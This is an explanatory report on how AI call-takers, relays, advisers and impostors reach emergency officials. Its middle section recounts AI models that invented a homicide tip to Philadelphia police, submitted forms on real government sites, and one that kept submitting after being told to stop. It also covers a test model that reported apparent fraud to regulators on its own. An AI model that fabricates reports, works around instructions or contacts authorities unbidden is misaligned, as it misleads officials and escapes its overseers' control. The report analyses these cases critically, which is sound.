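# AI systems that communicate with officials in emergencies: identity, disclosure and over-reliance

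## How do AI systems come to communicate with officials in emergencies?

In emergencies, officials such as dispatchers, police officers, emergency managers, mayors and ministers depend on what other people tell them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry part of that communication. In some US counties, software answers the non-emergency line and transfers some callers to a person. Other software transcribes or translates emergency calls while a dispatcher listens, and some emergency managers use chatbots to digest information. Officials also receive unsolicited messages written by AI, including at least one invented tip about a homicide, as well as false reports from impostors who use synthetic voices.

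An official who receives messages from an AI system in an emergency faces three problems. The first is identity, meaning who or what is communicating and whether it has the authority it claims. The second is disclosure, or what the official learns about the nature of the system and about the instructions and goals behind its messages. The third is how far to rely on the system. The official can err by following incorrect advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). How hard these problems are depends a good deal on how the system came to be in the conversation.

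### From a caller to the responders

In the United States, an emergency report usually begins as a call to 911. An emergency communications centre answers the call and sends out police, firefighters and ambulances. A mobile phone signals the nearest tower, and the tower's position determines which centre gets the call. According to Lake County, Indiana's *Guide to Calling 911*, some calls reach the wrong centre and staff there have to transfer them. The dispatcher also gets only a general location, so staff have to ask the caller for the exact one.

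Dispatchers follow a script for much of their questioning. Lake County Emergency Communications, which serves 17 communities and 42 public safety agencies, uses a commercial protocol named Priority Dispatch that prompts the dispatcher with the most important questions. The dispatcher types the answers into a computer-aided dispatch system, which assigns the call a priority, according to the Porter County Sheriff. A person still chooses whom to send. When calls outnumber the officers nearby, according to Knox County, Nebraska's *911 Frequently Asked Questions*, dispatchers weigh the urgency of each call against the need to keep police coverage across the county, and they revise the priority if a caller phones back with new information. Before a patrol car leaves, a dispatcher and at least one computer program have reduced the caller's account to something like an address, a category and a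 priority, and the officers work from that summary.

A flood or a large wildfire produces many such reports and draws in agencies that seldom work together. Officials from those agencies coordinate the response at the emergency operations centre. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) describes emergency managers as connectors who bring together the hospitals, utilities, police and public works departments that hold the expertise, resources and authority. To do this, managers need a common operating picture, a shared and current view of what has happened and who is doing what about it. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) found that separate systems and processes leave gaps in this view, which delay communication, resource allocation and real-time decisions.

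More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to figures cited in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). A decision to evacuate a district may rest on one person's reading of dozens of partial reports, and people readily use machines to condense reports.

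### Four arrangements

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to write, summarise, translate and converse. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending messages or filling in forms, with limited human supervision. The principal of an AI system is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An official needs to know the principal for the same reason a judge needs to know which client a lawyer represents. An AI call-taker on a county's telephone line acts for the county's own agency, but an agent that emails a police department may act for a principal the police have never heard of.

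AI reaches officials in four main ways, and they differ in who holds the controls.

| Arrangement | Who controls the system | What the official can know about it |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser that the agency has chosen | The agency, within the limits of the vendor's product | Its maker, purpose and contract terms; its error rate only if somebody keeps count |
| A relay that transcribes, summarises or translates a caller's words | The agency and its vendor, while the caller supplies the content | That software stands in between; its accuracy only where the official can compare the output with the call |
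| An agent that contacts officials itself | A user, company or developer outside the agency, perhaps without close supervision | At first, only what the message contains |
| An impostor using AI | A person who hides that control | Nothing reliable from the contact alone |

Snohomish County, Washington, uses an adviser of the first sort, a program named CORA. It follows live 911 calls without speaking to the caller and ticks off the details that the dispatcher has collected, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Its maker, the Seattle start-up Aurelian, also supplies the county's non-emergency assistant, AVA. The county's 911 centre sent Aurelian 1,000 recent non-emergency calls to build AVA on, and the product can be changed in near real time (SNO911, 2026). That is convenient, but it also means that what a dispatcher learned last month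 about how the system behaves may no longer hold.

In Norfolk, Virginia, software from the company RapidSOS acts as a relay, transcribing 911 calls live so that call-takers and supervisors can read along, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). Carbyne, another emergency-software firm, sells a program that detects the caller's language, shows an English translation on the call-taker's screen and translates the call-taker's English into the caller's language, according to Police1's *Carbyne’s Apex emergency call handling system now offers AI-driven two-way translation capabilities*, a reprinted press release. The call-taker still hears the caller's voice, which helps with tone, but a call-taker who doesn't speak the language can't use it to catch a mistranslated symptom.

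Officials have far less information about contacts from outside. Taylor briefly notes in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude wrote the invented homicide tip, which reached the Philadelphia police through their website. An impostor may also call with a software-generated voice to attempt swatting, which is making a false report to send armed police to a target.

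The AI call-takers that now answer non-emergency lines act mostly as relays, since they collect a caller's details and pass them on. Unlike a transcription program, they can also finish a call without involving a human. If an assistant texts a caller a link to an online form and ends the call, no official has heard that person. The rule for when to bring in a human therefore determines which reports officials get.

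### Where a human takes over

Centres have turned to these AI call-takers because the same staff usually answer both emergency and non-emergency lines. In Anoka County, Minnesota, about two-thirds of the roughly 1,100 daily calls are non-emergency calls, according to CBS News' *Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls*. Norfolk's police chief told the city council in August 2026 that 16 of the 911 division's 83 positions were vacant.

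Lake County, Indiana, began using an AI call-taker named AVA for non-emergency calls during a critical staffing shortage, and it handled more than 35,000 calls in the months to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Several other counties use assistants with the same name and have described in some detail how the assistant transfers a call to a person.

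In a demonstration released by Kitsap County, Washington, a woman calls the non-emergency line to report that somebody broke into her car and stole her purse. The assistant says it is automated, takes the address, the value of the loss and a telephone number, and texts her a link to the police report form. In the other example, a caller begins, "I think I'm following a drunk driver." The software flags a potential emergency and asks the caller to hold for a dispatcher or hang up and dial 911 (KIRO 7, *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County*, 2026). In Clark County, Washington, the details the assistant has gathered are passed on when a call is transferred, so the caller need not start again, according to *Meet AVA*, a notice from the county's 911 agency, CRESA.

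Brown County, Wisconsin, uses broader criteria for transferring calls to a dispatcher. Its operations manager told Goska, in *Brown County dispatch employs AI to answer non-emergency calls*, that the system transfers a call if the caller asks for a dispatcher or sounds frustrated or apprehensive, or if something in the background seems wrong. Dispatchers also monitor all of the assistant's calls in real time and get a transcript when a call is transferred. It is unclear how well the software detects frustration or a suspicious noise over a bad phone line, because the county has offered only its own favourable impression after less than a month of use.

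In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI assistant nicknamed Lezle immediately transfers callers who say words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". It took close to 5,000 calls in almost two months and handled more than half of them without a dispatcher. Taylor reports that, according to a dispatcher there, the assistant initially told some people who reported car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash. A driver who calmly reports a collision may use none of the trigger words, so the transfer rule can miss such calls. Dispatchers reported the problem to their administrators, who either fix such faults themselves or refer them to the programmer.

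Live monitoring like Brown County's might catch such a mistake while the caller is still on the line, but it uses up some of the attention that the assistant was meant to free. The published results don't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because nearly all of them measure workload. Brown County's assistant handles about 60% of non-emergency calls. Norfolk's operators took about a third fewer non-emergency calls in the first week or so. SNO911 cites a centre in Grant County, Washington, that automates 75 to 80% of its non-emergency calls. Each figure comes from the agency or a vendor's customer, and none shows how many callers needed a responder but got a web link. More centres are still adopting assistants. The Salt Lake Valley's centre plans to start using one on 4 December, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

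In New Orleans, software answers some 911 calls itself. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 service, has used the tool since autumn 2023, only for duplicate reports of car crashes. One rush-hour collision can prompt many calls, and a caller with a different emergency then waits behind them. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the tool picks up a call only if the crash has already been reported, responders have been notified, every operator is busy, and the call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. It tells callers that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, puts the caller back in the queue for a human. If the caller says "yes", the tool explains that the centre knows about the accident and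 asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have something to add. Others can hang up. The centre keeps the recording and the call data either way.

This design is much narrower than a general call-taker, and it passes doubtful cases to a person. The software now handles between 15 and 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash, according to OPCD figures in IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. An OPCD spokesman said that the district had audited every call during the trial and that "100 percent were processed properly", but the district did not explain what counted as proper. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, objected that a single missed case could lead to a death. Such a miss is most likely after the caller answers "yes" to confirm the crash. A passer-by who has also seen smoke under one of the cars must then judge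 whether the dispatchers already know about it, whereas a trained call-taker would have asked for such details before the tool was introduced.

Two other Tulane professors, Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, pointed out that the tool does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI system. Many residents learned of the tool from an August 2026 headline in the *Shreveport Times* saying that AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of a human. The article itself noted that the tool would not replace dispatchers, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, the district's director, Fasold, answered that the district would not extend the tool to any other kind of call until it could ensure that the tool worked for those calls.

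### AI in the emergency operations centre

A dispatch centre knows which AI system it has put on its phone lines, but it is less clear which systems emergency operations centres use. Three US research efforts have tried to find out. One surveyed products, one asked practitioners, and one had practitioners design tools on paper.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Jensen and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, divided emergency management into 45 task areas and looked for AI-enabled products that could serve each. They queried LLMs and company databases, ran structured web searches, and reviewed lists of conference exhibitors and recommendations from people in the field. They found 1,892 candidates and removed duplicates and anything out of scope, which left 1,179 products from 717 companies. A chain of LLM agents then collected each product's features from public sources,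 and automated tools and human reviewers checked the results.

About 53% of the products Jensen and colleagues examined support disaster response, 36% support recovery and only 12% support preparedness. More than 40% are general-purpose products not designed specifically for emergencies. One in five needs another product to work, and 68% of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help. Jensen and colleagues rarely found AI governance assurance that anyone could verify. This is the most important result for an official deciding how far to trust such a tool, because it leaves buyers to rely mostly on the vendor's own description.

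The RAND team counted more than a thousand products on offer but did not observe which ones any agency uses. They worked almost entirely from public information and did not test any product's performance. Their use of LLMs for the search also favoured companies with a strong online presence. They say research is still needed on whether LLMs can effectively support emergency management tasks.

From December 2025 to March 2026, Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held workshops and interviews with 49 participants from 37 governmental, non-profit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. The Markle Foundation initiated both this study and RAND's. The first workshops, with officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns, covered how they work now, and later ones produced 40 possible uses for AI. Officials most often named situational awareness, or knowing what is going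 on, as their greatest challenge. One county official said, "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026."

Greenberg and Anderson found little use of sophisticated AI but a fair amount of LLM use, for research, note-taking, translation, synthesis of information and the drafting of incident action plans. Some participants had a model that their organisation had approved. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts and said that they entered only public information there. In those cases the agency has not chosen the LLM, and the use fits the table badly because an official who reads a colleague's summary may not know that an LLM helped produce it. The study can establish that this happens but not how common it is, because the opening round covered only 14 jurisdictions and the sponsor aims to foster responsible adoption.

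In spring 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran exercises for the US Department of Homeland Security in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle. The exercises tested ideas for tools rather than working systems. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) describes how emergency managers, firefighters, police, utility staff and others were split into small groups, each assigned one step of the mitigation phase, the long-term work of making future disasters less harmful. The groups first agreed on what a solution must achieve and avoid. Working in pairs, participants then traced everyday difficulties to their causes. Next, they designed imaginary tools by choosing cards that specified what a technology can do, what it looks like and how people control it, and they justified each choice. On a final worksheet, they considered how work would change if the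 tool functioned perfectly and how somebody might misuse it.

The exercises yielded 13 technology profiles, including an AI agent for emergency public information, real-time generation of alerts and warnings, and shared situational awareness. Participants judged impact and feasibility by discussion, so the profiles are evidence of what practitioners want, but not of whether an AI-written warning would be correct. In the follow-up, Barr and colleagues looked at how AI agents might merge data from separate agencies into one common operating picture. Their list of promising technologies includes protocols for agents to exchange messages and ways of tracking where data came from. In such a network, an official might read a conclusion that had passed through several programs since any person last saw the underlying report, and could trace it back to that report only through the record of where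 the data came from.

### Why an emergency makes the three problems harder

With enough time, an official could resolve most doubts about a contact or an AI system's advice by making enquiries, but dispatchers don't have that time. The director of the Anoka County centre told CBS News that four buildings had been on fire at once the day before, followed by a grass fire, and that her staff were overwhelmed. The standard way to check a doubtful contact is a callback, in which the official ends the contact and reaches the supposed sender through a number already on file. That takes a few minutes, which may be all the time available when somebody has stopped breathing. Checking an AI system's advice against the original recording also takes time that dispatchers may not have.

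A disaster can also cut the continuous internet connection that most products in the RAND survey need, so an agency may lose its AI adviser when it has the most questions. The second line needed for a callback may be down too. When a network is failing, honest callers get through in unusual ways, such as on borrowed phones or through the wrong centre. An unfamiliar number is therefore a poor reason to suspect a caller during a hurricane, even though it is a reasonable one on an ordinary day.

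Participants in the Aspen Digital workshops said they feared misjudging an indicator amid the noise, and so failing to act or taking the wrong action. Whether to respond to a report depends on how likely it is to be true and how harmful each error would be. Let p be the probability that the report is true, M the harm from ignoring a true report and F the harm from responding to a false one. Ignoring the report has an expected harm of p × M, and responding has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Responding is therefore better when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed emergency is 99 times as harmful as a wasted trip, the dispatcher should send help whenever the chance that the report is true is above 1%.

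That low bar helps frightened and incoherent callers, but it also helps impostors, who have to be only slightly believable. The bar rises with F, which grows when every unit is busy, because a crew at a false alarm keeps someone else waiting. F grows much more when the response is itself dangerous. Sending armed officers to an innocent family's home can get someone killed, and if M is only four times F, the dispatcher should want a probability above 20% before sending them in. If there is a real gunman, though, the dispatcher has very little time to check the report.

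## When should an AI system be allowed to contact the authorities itself?

In July 2026, an AI system sent the Philadelphia police an invented homicide tip, although nobody had asked it to contact them. No life was at stake, and the tip did no known harm. The police and Anthropic have since published accounts of the incident, which show in some detail how such a message comes about.

### The Philadelphia tip

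Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about unsolved killings. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and it claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" around a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. But the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

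Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Those rules cover the usual ways a program can do damage on a website, but they don't forbid sending a form. On a page built to collect tips, sending a tip is an obvious example task, and a program with nothing true to report can complete it only by inventing something. The ban on personal data may have made matters worse, because it would explain why the model left the contact fields empty, which gave the police nobody to call back.

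The website accepted an unsigned message because the police had designed it to. When the department launched the site, Deputy Police Commissioner Dennis Wilson said that anonymous tips could restart cold cases, according to WHYY's *Philly Police creates unsolved murder website in hopes of catching killers*. Requiring a verified name would keep out many AI-written tips, but it would also drive away some witnesses who fear retaliation.

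A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it, and the police have not explained what triggered the filter. It may have detected an automated submission, or it may have reacted to a short, vague message without a sender, in which case it would discard the same words from a nervous but genuine witness. Staff also vet every tip before anyone follows it up. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, the department said it regards a tip as "a lead to assess – not an established fact". A detective on an old case would have had time to notice that the page contained no description of a suspect, but a dispatcher who receives an equally vague report of a man with a gun has to decide at once.

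Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, and notified the police nine days later, on 7 October. These dates come from a statement the police released on 9 October, before Anthropic published its own report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Much of the first delay was due to where Anthropic was looking. Its review of test transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which internet access was meant to be off, and only later extended to tests that deliberately gave a model live internet access, according to the passage of its report reproduced in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The further nine days are harder to excuse, because by then the company knew that a police department held a false statement.

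The police called the delay unacceptable. In an emergency, even the nine days would be far too long. Reading transcripts afterwards can help a developer improve its next test, but a false emergency report has to be withdrawn within minutes, before responders arrive.

Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says further analysis may change its view. This explanation is plausible, because the test called for example tasks and the model had nothing obvious to gain from deceiving a detective, but Anthropic is interpreting its own model's transcript. The model's intent makes little difference to the police, since an invented witness statement can mislead an investigator either way, but it matters more for the remedy. If a model lies to achieve a goal, the developer has to change its training, whereas if it treats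 a live form as an exercise, the developer can prevent most of the harm by blocking its access to live forms.

### Forms sent to the State Department

Anthropic's models also filed 20 applications for US visas. A State Department official confirmed that a model under test had submitted 19 in August 2025 and another in May 2026, according to PJ Media. The department did not process them because all were incomplete, according to a spokesman cited in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic did not tell the department about the first 19 until October 2026, more than 13 months after they arrived.

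Anthropic's report of 9 October describes two other cases in which a model submitted forms it should not have. In one evaluation, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. In another, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted the form several times, apparently expecting one more confirmation page. Anthropic did not name the agency that received the practice form, so it is unclear whether the visa applications belong to either case.

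Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. The practice form fits this description well, but the homicide tip doesn't, because Claude met no obstacle. Anthropic had not thought to forbid what Claude did. Training a model to give up when it meets an obstacle would help prevent cases like the practice form, but not cases like the homicide tip.

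Since finding these cases, Anthropic has ended the test that produced the tip and added a validation step to future ones, according to the police account in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026). It has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that the new blocking measures stopped all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them, but this was a fairly weak test because the company already knew what those cases looked like. The report announces no change to web access in Anthropic's customer products and does not estimate how often agents outside the company send such forms.

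Most of these incidents would not happen if ordinary web-browsing agents could draft messages to public authorities but needed a person's approval to send them. The case in which Haiku 4.5 continued despite the instruction to stop suggests that telling the model about this rule isn't enough. The software around the model has to block the message until a person approves it. This would take the user a few seconds, and most people who apply for a visa or write to the police would want to read the text first anyway.

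### Deliberate reports of wrongdoing

The model in Philadelphia had nothing to report, but Anthropic has also tested what its models do when they find apparent evidence of a crime. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional pharmaceutical company and found signs that somebody had manipulated clinical trial data. It notified the US Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission (the financial-markets regulator) and a newsroom, and included detailed documentation, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*.

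Nobody had told the model to contact a regulator, and The Decoder describes the prompts as vague. The system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model, gives more detail. The model often took bold action of this sort when it encountered egregious wrongdoing, had tools such as a command line, and had been told in its standing instructions something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". Few businesses would deliberately give an assistant that combination of access and encouragement.

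An official would probably take such a report much more seriously than the Philadelphia tip, because it has documents attached and goes to bodies with authority over the matter. But every document in the test was a fake that researchers had planted, and the model had no colleague to ask about them. Someone with worse motives could plant forged emails in a rival company's files so that the rival's own AI system reports the "crime". The regulator would then receive an accusation from inside the company, from a source with no apparent grudge. If the forged emails described hostages in the building, the culprit would have carried out a swatting without ever speaking to the police.

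It is uncertain how often this would happen outside a laboratory. O'Reilly's commentary *Whistle-Blowing Models* reports no known case in ordinary use, although other researchers had reproduced the behaviour in Claude and in other models. Anthropic writes on its Alignment Science Blog that the relevance of test transcripts to real risk depends on whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in practice and whether the model behaves in the audit as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may act differently. The company drew its main case studies from runs in which the model did not say that it was in an evaluation, but it concedes that this cannot rule out subtler forms of awareness. The Opus 4 result therefore shows that a model can report its users to the authorities, but it gives little indication of how many officials should expect such a report.

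The O'Reilly commentary traces the behaviour to conflicts in the model's instructions. Developers tell most models not to assist illegal activity and also to respect the user's privacy. A model can't easily do both when a user seems to be committing a crime. It also can't reliably tell a crime from a story about one, because someone planning a murder can ask very similar questions to someone writing a murder mystery.

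The same commentary predicts that lawmakers will want models to inform the police once they know that models can. Its writer compares this with an episode at Bell Labs in 1977, when a colleague in the pay-phone group worked out how to count the coins that callers lost on failed calls. The group's manager ordered everyone never to mention it, because regulators who learned that the debt could be calculated might make telephone companies repay it. The analogy is good but limited, because a telephone company could count coins accurately and nobody has shown that a chatbot can identify crimes nearly as well. A legal duty to report would push companies to pass on doubtful cases, which the police would have to sort.

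### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models to leave contacting the authorities to a person. *Claude's constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave, accepts that a model might in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission once it has exhausted other options. It asks Claude to rule this out for now, on the grounds that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it is working for or decline to continue. When somebody's life is at risk, Claude should direct the user to emergency services, even if the business that deployed it has restricted it to other subjects.

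OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives much the same guidance. If a conversation suggests imminent danger, the model should urge the user to contact emergency services or a crisis line, but should not try to intervene directly.

Anthropic's reasons are especially strong in emergencies. A regulator can spend a month investigating a mistaken report about trial data, but a mistaken report of a shooting sends armed officers to someone's door within minutes. However, Anthropic's objection in the constitution is to reports that nobody has authorised, so people can still give permission in advance. For example, a man with epilepsy might ask an assistant to call for help whenever he stops answering.

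### When the user can't make the call

Advising someone to call an ambulance doesn't help if they can't make the call. A person who has taken an overdose may tell a chatbot about it and then stop replying. Someone having a stroke may be able to type a few words but not speak, and someone hiding from a violent partner may not dare to speak. In each case, the chatbot may be the only way for anyone else to find out. When someone writes that they have already swallowed pills, the chance of a real emergency is well above the 1% threshold for sending help.

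OpenAI made the opposing argument in August 2025, when it said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. People who expect a chatbot to send officers to their home may stop confiding in it, and then it can't advise them to seek help. The following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an exception for users under 18. If such a user was thinking of suicide, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. The exception makes sense if one thinks that protecting a child's life justifies a greater loss of privacy than protecting an adult's. It also requires the company to work out which users are under 18.

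Even if an AI system were allowed to contact the authorities, the dispatcher would still face practical difficulties, the worst of which is locating the user. A mobile call comes with a general location, but a company that runs a chatbot may have only an account name and an internet address. That address may indicate the right city, or the wrong country if the user connects through a virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere. A user who has passed out cannot tell the dispatcher which flat they are in.

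A message from a company's data centre doesn't pass through a mobile tower near the user, so the company would have to work out which of several thousand US emergency call centres to contact and find a number that the centre answers. The call centre would also need a way to authenticate the company, since an impostor could claim to be the company.

A chatbot may also be unable to answer the questions a dispatcher asks every caller, such as whether the patient is breathing, whether anyone else is in the room, or whether an attacker still has a knife. It can pass on what the user typed, but it can't see the room. If the company has no phone number for the user, the dispatcher can't call back either. The agency would then have to choose between sending a crew to an approximate address based on a few typed sentences and doing nothing.

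### Automatic crash calls from phones

Phones already make emergency calls on their own. Apple introduced crash detection in September 2022, with the iPhone 14 and that year's watches. Software monitors the motion sensors, the microphone and other instruments for the pattern of a severe car crash. If it detects one, it displays a warning, sounds an alarm and counts down. If the owner doesn't cancel, the device calls emergency services and plays a recorded message that includes its coordinates.

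The feature has helped save people. In December 2022, a car went off a mountain road in California's Angeles National Forest and fell about 300 feet into a canyon. The phone detected the crash, and although there was no mobile coverage, the two people in the car reached rescuers over its satellite link.

That same month, skiers were setting it off by accident. The 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic crash calls from four ski areas in a single weekend, and none involved an emergency. It received 185 automatic calls in ten days of January 2023. In Japan, the fire department of Kita-Alps Nagano, another skiing district, counted 134 false calls among 919 emergency calls in a little over five weeks, or about one in seven. Dispatchers had to treat each call as possibly real, so they called the phone back, and if nobody answered, somebody had to go and look for the skier.

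These figures come from ski resorts in the product's first winter, when Apple was adjusting the software, so they don't give the usual rate of false calls. But they do show how a detector that works on roads can fail somewhere its designers hadn't anticipated. A chatbot might similarly raise false alarms over a newly popular role-playing game or a school class writing crime stories.

Crash detection avoids several problems that an alert from a chatbot company would create. Because the call comes from the phone, the network routes it like any other, the dispatcher gets a location and a number to call back, and the open line may carry sounds from the scene. A chatbot running on a phone could have the same advantages if it placed the call through the phone instead of sending a message from the company's servers. The recorded voice in a crash detection call also tells the dispatcher immediately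 that a machine has called and why. Dispatchers in Summit County could therefore learn that these calls usually meant a fallen skier, which would have been much harder if the calls had sounded like they came from frightened people.

The countdown before the call is perhaps the most useful feature to copy. It lets someone who was joking or writing fiction cancel, but the call still goes through if the user is unconscious, so the calls that go through are more likely to be real. However, a violent partner who has taken the phone can also cancel the call, and a loud alarm may give away a person who is hiding. A countdown also doesn't help when the danger comes from the user, because someone planning an attack would cancel the call.

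### How many alerts would be real?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a company examines 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which involve a real emergency. Its detector catches 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 999,900 conversations. It raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are real.

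In general, let b be the share of conversations that involve an emergency, s the share of emergencies that the detector catches and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. The proportion of alerts that are real is then

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

The result depends heavily on b, which the company can't control and may not know. The same detector gives very different results as b changes:

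| Real emergencies per 1,000,000 conversations | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

All these numbers are invented, but they show how to compare a chatbot's alerts with the thresholds for sending help. An alert with an 8% chance of being real passes the 1% threshold for an ambulance but not the 20% threshold for armed officers. If emergencies are ten times rarer, the alert no longer justifies even an ambulance. An agency therefore can't sensibly have one rule for all AI alerts. It needs to know what kind of emergency an alert concerns and how often earlier alerts of that kind were right.

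The threshold for sending an ambulance also rises when crews are busy, and at 8% a centre would send about 12 crews for each real emergency. An emergency communications centre already short of dispatchers would have good reason to refuse the service altogether, however many lives the company calculated it would save.

A second check can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. Suppose that trained reviewers read all 1,090 flagged conversations and pass on 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. The authorities then receive 81 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so roughly 62% are real, which meets even the 20% bar. But the reviewers miss nine emergencies, on top of the ten that the detector missed. Review also delays the alerts, and for somebody who has stopped breathing, a ten-minute delay is as bad as no alert.

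The workload could also be enormous. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users a week, that came to more than a million people. Presumably few of them were minutes from death, and a detector would have to identify those few using only what they had typed.

### Who decides at OpenAI?

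OpenAI uses a two-stage process for threats against other people. As the company described it in August 2025, software picks out conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others and sends them to a small team of trained reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account. If they conclude that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police. People therefore decide whether to refer a case, but the reviewers see only the conversations that the software picks out, so they cannot correct the cases it misses.

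In June 2025, OpenAI's detection process flagged the account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI banned the account at the time. Some employees discussed whether to tell the police, but the company concluded that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. The detector had worked, so any failure lay in the human judgment or in the rule the reviewers had to apply.

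OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened the rule so that its reviewers could refer a case even if the user had not named a target, a method and a time. Specialists in mental health and behaviour would help with difficult cases, and Canadian police would have a direct contact at the company. OpenAI said that under the new rules it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. Canadian ministers had pressed the company hard after the shooting, much as the O'Reilly commentary had predicted, although they pressed its staff and not the model.

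OpenAI's reason for changing the rule is understandable, but it is hard to tell whether the new rule is better. A single terrible case shows what the old rule missed, but not how many harmless people will be reported to the police under the new one. Some murderers say violent things without naming a target or a time, but so do angry people, novelists and teenagers. Judging the rule would require knowing how many referrals it produces, how many of them the police find justified, and what happens to the people in the others.

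The bar for a referral should depend largely on how the police will respond. A low bar is reasonable if an officer checks whether the person owns guns and perhaps visits, because a false alert then does limited harm, but not if the referral leads to an armed raid. The company can make the milder response more likely by sending the user's actual words with the reviewer's reasons, and by naming an employee whom the police can call back. The police might trust a bare warning from a well-known AI company more than the evidence justifies.

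Human review suits threats like the one in Tumbler Ridge, where almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, but it is too slow for an overdose or a stroke. A feature that the user has switched on beforehand is better for those emergencies. The user's own phone places the call after a countdown, and a recorded voice says at once that software is calling.

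## Can officials recognise an AI voice or an impostor by listening?

An impostor can use a cloned voice, which is a synthetic copy of a particular person's speech, to pass as that person. Experiments suggest that listening is now a poor way to tell a clone from the real person. In an emergency, however, whether a voice is cloned often affects what officials should do less than one might expect.

### The false Rubio and the false captain

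In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text message with an invitation to talk on Signal. These details come from a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio* (2025). The department thought the impostor was probably after information or access to accounts.

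The cable went to all US diplomatic and consular posts on 3 July and suggested that staff warn their outside contacts, according to TRT World. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who said the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The published accounts don't name the recipients, say whether any of them replied, or explain how the department learned of the messages. A minister could have believed the voice and still given nothing away, so the hoaxes' failure doesn't show that the recipients recognised an impostor.

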